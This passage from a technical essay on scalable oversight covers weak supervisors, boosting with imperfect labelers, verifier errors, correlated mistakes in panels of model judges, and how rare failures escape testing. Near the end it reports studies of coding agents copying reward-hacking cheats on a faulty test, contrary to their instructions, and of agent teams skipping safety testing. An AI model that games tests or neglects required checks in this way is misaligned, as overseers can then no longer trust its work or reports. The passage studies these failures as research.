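Another approach is to improve the weak labels before training on them. In label refinement, the strong model receives some weakly labelled examples and writes its own answer to each question. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* illustrates this with the task of teaching the strong model to talk like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon 7B, answered in pirate style that John Wayne had played Billy the Kid in a film that actually starred Paul Newman. GPT-3.5, given other weak answers as examples, kept the style and named Newman.

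The theory behind this method treats a strong model as a mixture of concepts, here different personas. The model already knows how to answer under each concept, and the weak labels only have to show which concept to use. Ordinary fine-tuning does not separate the concept from the supervisor's factual mistakes. If it gives weight λ to the model's original behaviour and 1 − λ to the weak labels, the student's average squared error is at least

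(1 − λ)² × (supervisor's bias)² + λ² × (original model's bias)².

If the squared biases are 0.4 and 0.8, the bound is still 0.27 at the best choice, λ = 1/3, and more weak labels do not lower it.

The 2024 analysis concluded that refinement overcomes this problem. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, then showed in a more general theoretical model that refinement introduces its own error. The strong model has to infer the concept from imperfect examples and sometimes infers the wrong one. If it infers the pirate persona 90% of the time, one refined label in ten comes from another persona. With more of these labels, the student learns the same 90:10 mixture more precisely.

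Somerstep and colleagues also proved that the data contain enough information to do better. Their procedure recovers the correct weights of the concepts from the observed mixtures, and its error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. But it requires knowing the mathematical form of each distribution, and they call it idealized and say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their experiments on school mathematics problems confirmed that refinement falls short of training on good answers.

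Nobody can observe the concepts in this theory, so a company could not check directly whether its model is such a mixture. But it could have specialists check a sample of the refined labels to see how many are wrong. If most of the wrong labels answer a different question from the intended one, the model is probably inferring the wrong concept.

### The most accurate supervisor need not be the best

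A company that chooses the most accurate of several supervisors may not get the most accurate student. In the table of risk scores, the reviewer with an error of 1.00 produced a perfect student, while the reviewer with an error of 0.50 produced a student with an error of 0.50.

Li and Cai proved in November 2026 that this can happen to any degree with linear students and squared error. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can express the largest part of the supervisors' mistakes. If a company combines several supervisors and weights them by their own errors, it may give almost no weight to a supervisor whose mistakes are large but would all disappear in training.

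Knowing the misfit is not enough to make the choice either. Li and Cai constructed two possible truths that are consistent with the same inputs, supervisors' scores and trained students. The misfit with one of the supervisors is 1 under both truths, but the student's error is 3 lower than this supervisor's under one truth and 1 higher under the other. The theorem of Charikar and colleagues does not apply because both truths contain a part that the student cannot express.

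A few correct labels can resolve the choice. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, regardless of how many features the student has. Suppose there are five supervisors, and the average square of the correct scores is at most 1 for every kind of case. Then 100 correct scores are enough to choose weights whose expected error is within 0.04 of the best possible combination's. This assumes that the company already knows how the supervisors' and students' scores relate to one another, which it can estimate from unlabelled cases.

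The correct labels also have to cover the cases on which the supervisors differ. If 100 randomly chosen changes include none that involve encryption, they cannot show which supervisor teaches the student to judge encryption correctly. In Li and Cai's experiments, the correlation between the supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.34 when the supervisors' mistakes followed a pattern, compared with 0.70 when they did not. Those experiments used only synthetic data, so the correlation for real supervisors is still an open question.

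## Strong learners with weak data: boosting turned around

A supervisor who is usually wrong can still train an accurate student if there is a reliable way to recognize right answers. Amin and colleagues proved this for language models that train repeatedly on their own output. Such training can make a model steadily worse if the outputs aren't selected, a problem known as model collapse. They asked how much outside help a model needs to keep improving.

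Their theory pairs a powerful learner with poor data, the reverse of boosting, and makes three assumptions:

- Strong learner: after training, the model gives each answer to a prompt exactly as often as that answer appears in the prompt's training data.
- Weak labeler: on any set of prompts, an outside supervisor gives right answers to at least a fraction β. The labeler may succeed only on the easiest prompts and need not know which answers are right.
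- Quality check: a procedure determines without error whether the model's answer to a prompt is right.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Suppose the company wants a model to write programs for a fixed list of prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes k answers to every prompt.
2. The check looks for a right answer among them. If it finds one, the company adds that answer to the training data with a weight of 1.
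3. The labeler answers each remaining prompt once. The company adds all these answers without checking them, and they share a total weight of α.
4. The company retrains the model on the data from this round and all earlier ones.

Like AdaBoost's reweighting, step 3 directs effort towards the cases that earlier models got wrong. If there are N prompts, the theorem requires

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1 rounds and k ≥ (2 ln T + ln N)/β answers per prompt.

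With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the final model then has at most an ε chance of answering a random prompt from the list incorrectly.

For example, let β = 0.1 and α = ε = 0.01. The first two terms come to 53 and 20, so 74 rounds are enough. With 7,000 prompts, k has to be about 175. A labeler who is wrong nine times out of ten can therefore produce a model that is right 99% of the time. But over the 74 rounds, the model writes about 90 million answers that have to be checked, while the labeler writes at most about 70,000.

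### Why mostly wrong answers are enough

The proof assumes that the initial model gets everything wrong. In round 1, the labeler answers all 7,000 prompts and gets at least 700 right. The retrained model repeats those 700 answers and the check accepts them, so at most 6,300 prompts go to the labeler in round 2. The number keeps falling by at least 10% per round:

| Round | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
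|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent to the labeler, at most | 7,000 | 2,710 | 950 | 330 | 40 |

A prompt that gets its first right answer in round 10 already has nine wrong ones in the training data. But the weight α is divided among fewer prompts each round, so later answers count for more, and the right answer has at least 15% of the prompt's weight. The retrained model gives that answer at least 15% of the time, so it is almost certain to appear among the next 175 answers. The check then accepts it, and it enters the data again with a weight of 1, which raises its share of the prompt's weight to at least 94%.

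The guarantee covers only the prompts on the list. A lookup table of all the training answers would qualify as a strong learner, although it could not answer anything new. The company would need other evidence that the model can write programs for new prompts.

### Experiments on mathematics and code

Amin and colleagues tested versions of the algorithm on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python tasks (MBPP). The table shows accuracy on new problems, and the share of MBPP training tasks that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. All methods ran for five rounds except training on human solutions, which took one.

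| Training method | New GSM8K problems | New MBPP tasks | MBPP training tasks, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 27.4% | 69.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% | 99.7% |
| Own answers, no selection | 15.3% | 19.4% | 39.6% |
| Own answers, filtered by the check | 37.1% | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| Boosting | 44.6% | 32.8% | 84.0% |
| Boosting without the focus on hard prompts | 42.0% | 33.4% | 74.9% |

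On GSM8K, boosting beat filtering by 7.5 percentage points. About two thirds of that gain remained when the labeler answered randomly chosen prompts instead of the ones the model had failed, so targeting the failed prompts added only 2.6 points.

On MBPP, no method clearly won on new tasks, perhaps because there were only 374 training tasks. On those training tasks, filtering made the model's first attempt succeed much more often, but it did not increase the share of tasks the model could solve in 32 attempts. Boosting raised that share from 70% to 84%.

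The labeler in these experiments was the original Gemma 2 2B, not an outside expert. On GSM8K, it made 56,000 attempts per round, divided equally among the problems it received. For each problem, the researchers checked the attempts against the answer key and passed on only the correct ones, or a random wrong one if none were correct. The labeler therefore had no knowledge that the student lacked at the start, and the improvement came from extra search and the answer key.

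In a harder version, half of the labeler's answers were wrong, and boosting still reached 43.8% on new GSM8K problems. This supports the claim that the algorithm tolerates wrong answers, but it is little evidence that human supervisors could keep supplying correct ones.

### When the easy prompts run out

If the company could also check the labeler's answers, it could use a simpler method. It would keep asking the labeler about the unsolved prompts, save the right answers and train the model once at the end. With β = 0.1, 44 rounds would leave fewer than 1% of the prompts unsolved.

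Amin and colleagues argue that this would fail in practice because β would fall. If people can answer only the easiest coding prompts, asking similar people about the rest will produce far fewer right answers. The same objection applies to their own algorithm, which also sends the labeler only the remaining prompts. They reply that an improving model would help the labeler, who could correct a nearly right program instead of writing one from scratch. They add that a model's answers are easier to check automatically than a person's, because the model's answers can include reasoning in a form it recognizes.

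The reply is plausible when the model's failures are near misses, but the experiments did not test it, because the labeler never saw the student's attempts. They instead tested another remedy, a fixed budget that allows more attempts per problem as fewer problems remain. With this budget, the labeler's accuracy stayed roughly constant on GSM8K but fell on MBPP.

The guarantee can fail if β falls. If β starts at 10% and halves each round, 81% of the prompts may never get a right answer from the labeler. If the labeler can't answer 5% of the prompts correctly, β will be zero once only those remain. A real model might still solve some of them by generalizing from the others, but the theorem does not assume that it will.

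In theorem proving, progress can slow even with a strict check. In expert iteration, a model searches for proofs, a proof checker verifies them, and the model trains on the successes. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) reports spending over 20,000 CPU days on one large problem set and proving or disproving 17% of it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes work by Dong and Ma, who argued that expert iteration soon reaches a plateau because successes become rare. In their system, the model also proposes new statements that it can only just prove. This keeps successes coming, but an overseer would still need to know whether the skill carries over to the original hard problems.

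### How exact the check has to be

The theorem bounds how often the model's answers fail the check, so it bounds true error only if the check is right. If the check accepts a wrong program, that program enters the training data, the prompt does not go to the labeler, and no later step in the algorithm corrects the mistake.

The tests that come with MBPP make such mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares these tests, about three per task, with a larger set of about 105 per task. Zhang trained a small coding model with each set as its reward. During training on the original tests, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and an audit found that about 48% of these were actually wrong. However, after 400 training steps, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks than the model trained on the larger set. The wrong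 programs were mostly of kinds the model already wrote before training, and they did not become more common.

Proof checkers are stricter, but they verify only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and a person or a model still has to translate the intended claim into that statement. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checks on five collections of problems for the proof assistant Lean, some in several versions. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For non-negative whole numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula can look right but mean something else. Similarly, a proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is right.

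The company cannot find wrongly accepted answers by studying its training logs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for reinforcement learning with a fixed check that never rejects a right answer. The prompts, answers, verdicts and model parameters have the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. Even if the company knows that some are wrong, the logs do not show which, so the company cannot guarantee from the logs alone that a change to training will reduce wrong answers without also reducing right ones.

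Audits provide the missing information. Moya and colleagues obtained true verdicts on some accepted answers and used them to adjust training. In their language model experiment, ordinary training increased reward while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the decline.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that Egashira and colleagues periodically replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one. Doing so every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required doing so every second step.

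### Judgements without an exact check

Many judgements that oversight requires have no easy, exact check. Tests can show whether a program returns the expected output, but not whether its design is sound or whether it contains a flaw that no test covers. *Weaver*, a project on combining imperfect verifiers, describes high-quality verifiers as either hard to scale, like people, or limited in use, like Lean.

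Companies can use model judges instead, but these often accept wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker of maths answers accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. A model judge on the same test accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. On open-ended tasks, the judge's criteria can also be wrong. In another study, a strong judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. When other judges compared the answers without the list, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

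Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated retraining on data filtered by a biased verifier. The verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts only data that roughly fit it. For linear regression, they proved that repeated retraining can bring the model's estimate as close as desired to the verifier's, whatever the true value is. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11 and the model starts at 9.5. The model improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse as it approaches 11, ending with about twice its original error. In experiments with a model that draws handwritten digits, performance plateaued early or declined when the verifier was weaker.

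A check may also become less reliable as the student improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without a reference answer, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Suppose the weak model is wrong on 500 of 1,000 prompts and the strong one on 200. The verifier would accept 160 wrong answers from the weak model and 166 from the strong one, so slightly more errors would enter the training data from the strong model even though it makes less than half as many. These detection rates come from fixed sets of answers, and nobody has yet measured directly how they change during training.

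## Panels of weak supervisors and the errors they share

When no exact check exists, a company might ask several weak supervisors for a verdict and follow the majority. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 supports this for yes-or-no questions, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently. As the number of such voters grows, the accuracy of their majority rises toward 100%.

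A panel requires different supervisors' mistakes on the same example to be independent. The theorems on random label errors also assume independence, but between one supervisor's mistakes on different examples.

### Eleven judges

Suppose eleven judges review each code change, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are. If they err independently, the probability of this is

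Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), summed from k = 6 to 11,

or about 92%.

Now suppose that 20% of changes involve something that all the judges misunderstand, so they all fail together on these. Each judge is still right on 70% of all changes, which means being right on 87.5% of the remaining ones, where the judges err independently. The majority is right this often:

| Number of judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 | 51 |
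|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Shared failure on 20% of changes | 70% | 76.6% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The majority is right on at most 80% of changes, because every judge the company adds also votes wrong on the other 20%.

Shared errors also make agreement misleading. With independent errors, all eleven judges agree on about 2% of changes, and they are almost always right when they do. With the shared failure, they agree on 38% of changes, and 52% of these unanimous verdicts are wrong. When the judges split, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time, so a company that sent only the disputed changes to specialists would miss nearly all of the panel's mistakes.

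### What boosting does that voting does not

Boosting also ends in a vote, but it uses correct labels to make the rules differ. In Schapire's construction, the second rule is trained on examples where a copy of the first would do no better than chance. A plain majority vote over repeated runs lacks this step, and Schapire reports Kearns's argument against such a vote.

A panel of supervisors has no correct labels, so nothing forces the second supervisor to differ from the first in a useful way. The company could treat the majority's verdict as the truth and train new supervisors on the cases where earlier ones departed from it, but those cases would never include the mistakes that all the supervisors share. It could also reward a new supervisor for disagreeing with the others, but the new supervisor could earn that reward by being wrong where they are right.

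Weighting the votes would not help either. As in the minimax argument, no weighting can correct a mistake that every judge makes.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards:

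| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The figures for chance agreement assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, so some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially misleading option. The cause matters little to an overseer, because the judges still make the same mistake.

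Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. On Helm, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

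Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. On both benchmarks they used, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

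Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity affects judging. Nine models judged written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The judges still favoured similar models after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A panel may therefore be most lenient towards a system that makes the same mistakes as its judges.

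### How many independent judges a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics converts shared errors into an effective number of judges. If n judges have equal error rates and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of their errors varies as much as it would for

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of judges is worth only 2.5 independent ones.

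*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 questions, the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

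The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of questions, barely more than the best single judge, at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, and split verdicts were wrong 37% of the time. Unlike in the example with eleven judges, agreement was still evidence that the verdict was right, but it was far weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

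Better ways of counting the votes hardly helped. Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors to 0.46. Some of the questions are ambiguous, which could explain part of the result. But even on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent ones. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the data.

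Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured newer models on 400 pairs of chatbot replies. For each pair, the judge had to pick the better reply:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
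| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges in the third row come from competing companies, yet their errors had the highest correlation. Adding the open models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was still less accurate than the three frontier judges alone. On a second dataset, where the frontier models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, scoring 71.3% against the frontier panel's 68.0%. A panel's accuracy therefore depends on both how accurate its judges are and how independent their errors are.

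Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the correlation between the best judges' errors. If the key is wrong about a pair, every judge that picks the better reply appears to make the same error. If the key is wrong on 4% of pairs and three judges each agree with it on 92%, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.43 even if their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues showed that random changes to the key barely affect the correlation for ten open judges, but those judges are wrong so often that a few bad labels matter much less.

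Some measures of correlation are even weaker evidence of shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It defines an error as the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Two forecasters who correctly gave each flip of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have errors with a correlation of 1, because neither could foresee the results.

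### Why correlation does not settle how good the vote is

The correlation between pairs of judges also leaves out how often the whole panel fails. Imagine two panels that each judge 100 changes. In both, each of three judges is wrong on 20 changes, and any two of them are wrong together on five. The correlations are therefore identical, but the results can still differ:

| | All three wrong | Two wrong | One wrong | Majority right |
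|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 5 | 0 | 45 | 95% |
| Panel B | 0 | 15 | 30 | 85% |

In panel A, no method of choosing among the judges can exceed 95% accuracy. In panel B, each change has at least one judge who is right about it, so a perfect method could reach 100%, but a majority vote is less accurate than in panel A.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends directly measuring how often all the models fail on the same question. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 17 models all failed on 5.2% of questions, so no method of voting or choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. For each of 130 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, at least one of 52 models was right. With that many models, one may be right by luck, and an overseer would still have to work out which model was right. Measuring how often all the models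 fail also requires knowing the correct answers.

### Choosing judges that differ

Companies often try to avoid shared mistakes by having a model from one family check a model from another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two judges accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

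p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

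The formula shows why the benefit is small. If each judge accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering the share each judge accepts to 15% reduces the share both accept to 6.8%. A company choosing a second judge should therefore not give up much accuracy to get one from a different developer.

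The company could detect some shared mistakes without correct labels by asking each judge separately whether "this change is safe" is true and whether "this change is unsafe" is true. If two judges accept both statements, they must share a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues found that this kind of check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models' written answers both accepted, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The check cannot expose a mistake that both judges make consistently. If both always rate flawed encryption code as safe, they will also deny that it is unsafe and pass the check.

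To find consistent misconceptions, the company needs some reliable verdicts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' shared errors and choose a voting method. For panels that check facts, *JuryProbe* (2026) instead sends the panel's approvals to a further check against evidence when the risk of a shared mistake is high. This would address the problem with unanimous verdicts in the eleven-judge example, provided the check can detect what the panel missed.

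### Boosting and bagging the supervisors

Researchers have also tried to make weak supervisors differ through training. An early attempt, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, used small GPT-2 models to supervise larger ones on science questions. It compared boosting with bagging, in which each model trains on a different random sample of the data and the models then vote:

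| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | GPT-2 medium as student | GPT-2 large as student | GPT-2 XL as student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, before bagging | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 bagged models | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One model, before boosting | 68.5% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Three models boosted with AdaBoost | 68.6% | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.6% |

Bagging helped the supervisor and two of the three students. AdaBoost barely changed the supervisor and made the students slightly worse. AdaBoost's third model was right on only 52% of questions, about the same as guessing. A later model can be this inaccurate on ordinary questions and still be useful if it does better than guessing on the difficult examples it trained on, but the combined vote shows little sign of that here.

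Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, had more success with a version of AdaBoost for models that write their answers. It gives a separate weight to each token, a word or part of a word, and raises the weight of tokens that the latest model got wrong. The next model then trains mainly on those. Up to five models vote on each token of the final answer. In the main experiments, the weak models had 3 billion parameters and the student had 7 billion:

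| Questions | One weak model | Boosted weak models | Student of one weak model | Student of boosted models | Student with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (ARC), random split | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Cause and effect (Quartz), random split | 81.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| ARC, easy to hard | 43.0% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| Quartz, easy to hard | 81.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |

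In both projects, the researchers used one part of each dataset, with its correct labels, to train and reweight the weak models, which then labelled the other part for the student. Agrawal and colleagues also used a validation set with known answers to choose the number of models, and included the correctly labelled part in the student's training. These experiments apply boosting as the theory intends, with the small models as weak learners and the dataset as the source of correct labels.

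The last two rows most closely resemble oversight, because the correct answers cover only easy questions. The booster can then find and correct mistakes on easy questions, but not mistakes that the weak models make only on hard ones. Boosting still helped, but the student remained further behind one trained on correct labels than it did when the labelled questions were as hard as the others. On ARC, the gap was 4.5 percentage points instead of 0.7.

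The guarantee for this method is also weaker than Schapire's. Each new model only has to make fewer weighted errors than the original pretrained model, which may be wrong more than half the time.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that ensemble methods often need several teachers or repeated queries, which their trust functions avoid.

### Judges that influence one another

The eleven judges in the example voted separately. Suppose instead that the other ten see the first judge's verdict, and each has a 50% chance of copying it on each change. Every judge is still right 70% of the time, and there is still no question that they must all get wrong. But the majority is now right only about 73% of the time, down from 92%, because the other ten often repeat the first judge's mistakes. The company can prevent this by collecting all the verdicts before any judge sees another's. This is harder when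 AI agents work together and read one another's files.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of influence, with about 20,000 agents. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. Their instructions were to report any problem they could not solve and not to write code just to satisfy the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

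The supervisor's verdict had a large effect on whether agents copied a cheat. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no verdict attached, while 82% copied one that the record listed as accepted.

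Cheating also spread without any verdicts. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This happened on only one of two problems, and none of the 3,055 agents working on the other cheated. Behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents wrote code instead of judging it, so the results are indirect evidence about panels of judges. They show that one wrong verdict in a shared record can lead many agents to make a mistake they would rarely have made alone.

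### More reviewers, fewer checks

Members of a team can also fail together because each leaves a problem to the others. A lone reviewer might test the whole system 90% of the time, while nine reviewers who rely on one another might each do so only 10% of the time. At least one of the nine would then test it about 61% of the time.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents. They asked both a single agent and a team of one manager and eight programmers to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the results show which goal the agents favoured.

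With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, while with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about 1 point. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points.

The teams' transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they found fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to try to fix those they found. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The link was weaker for the recommender. The model that classified the transcripts was given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its classifications, although it had to support each finding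 with a quotation.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not consistently close the gap. They tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another and having the manager review everything. Telling the reviewers to focus on safety did not consistently close it either, nor did a group chat.

The most reliable solution was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. This brought teams close to the single agent's results in most cases, though on the recommender task it closed only part of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6. All the teams ran on Claude models, so other models may respond differently. Making one agent responsible for safety also makes the team depend heavily on that agent's judgement, and does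 not remove any blind spots the agent has.

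## When the overseen system changes the cases or reacts to the test

A guarantee of "at most 5% error" limits the average error over a distribution of cases, and most of the theorems so far assume that this distribution is the same in training, testing and use. An overseer may care more about a few grave failures than about the average. The distribution can also change, because people give a more capable system harder work or because the system behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

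### What an average can hide

Suppose a student is wrong on 0.1% of code changes, or about 1,000 in a million. Its mistakes could be scattered among trivial edits. They could also be all the changes to the code that checks passwords, if such changes make up 0.1% of the total. In general, if one kind of change makes up a share s of the total, then

error on that kind ≤ overall error / s.

If the overall error is 0.1%, the error can be at most 1% on a kind of change that makes up a tenth of all changes, and at most 10% on a kind that makes up a hundredth. On a kind that makes up a thousandth, the error can be as high as 100%.

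PAC learning bounds only the average error because, as Servedio points out, a learner might have to see every possible instance to rule out mistakes on very rare "corner cases". The average also gives all mistakes the same weight, so blocking a spelling correction counts as much as approving a change that exposes customers' passwords.

A boosted overseer can still fail on a rare kind of case, such as password changes. The weak learner must do better than chance even on a distribution made up only of password changes, but the bounds on error for new cases apply only to the average over all cases. If 10,000 training examples include only ten password changes, the final vote may be right on those ten and wrong on most other password changes.

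### How many tests a rare failure requires

If a system fails on a share p of cases, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−pn) and equals 5% when pn is about 3. A system that passes all n tests therefore has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no recorded complications. They state the rule for samples of more than 30.

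The number of tests grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 470 million |

If the company makes a million changes a year and a single failure of one type would ruin it, three million tests without such a failure would show only that it should expect fewer than one a year. To show that the chance of ruin is no more than about 1% a year, it would need 300 million tests without one.

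These numbers depend on the tests being independent and on someone noticing every failure. Three thousand variations on 30 situations may provide little more evidence than 30 tests. A reviewer who misses 20% of failures at random weakens the bound only slightly, from 3/n to 3.75/n. But if all the failures are in encryption code and the reviewer can't recognize failures there, no number of tests will reveal them.

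A company needs far fewer tests if it knows which kinds of change can cause a serious failure. Suppose serious failures can happen only in password changes, which make up 0.1% of all changes. If the company tests 3,000 password changes and finds no failure, the failure rate among them is below 0.1%, so fewer than one in a million of all changes fail this way. Random testing would need three million changes to support the same conclusion. The smaller number is enough only if no other kind of change can cause a serious failure, which the 3,000 tests do not check.

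### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose now that the mix of cases differs between testing and use, but no case is more than B times as frequent in use as in testing. Write P(x) for the frequency of case x in testing and Q(x) for its frequency in use. The error in use is the sum of Q(x) over all the cases that the student gets wrong. Since Q(x) is at most B × P(x) for each of them,

error in use ≤ B × error in testing.

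For example, suppose encryption changes make up 2% of the tests and 10% of use, and the mix of changes is otherwise the same. Then B is 5, and a student with an error of 1% in testing has an error of at most 5% in use. Its error in use is 5% if all its mistakes are on encryption changes and 0.92% if none are. The rule of three becomes 3B/n, so the company would need 15,000 tests without a failure, instead of 3,000, to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

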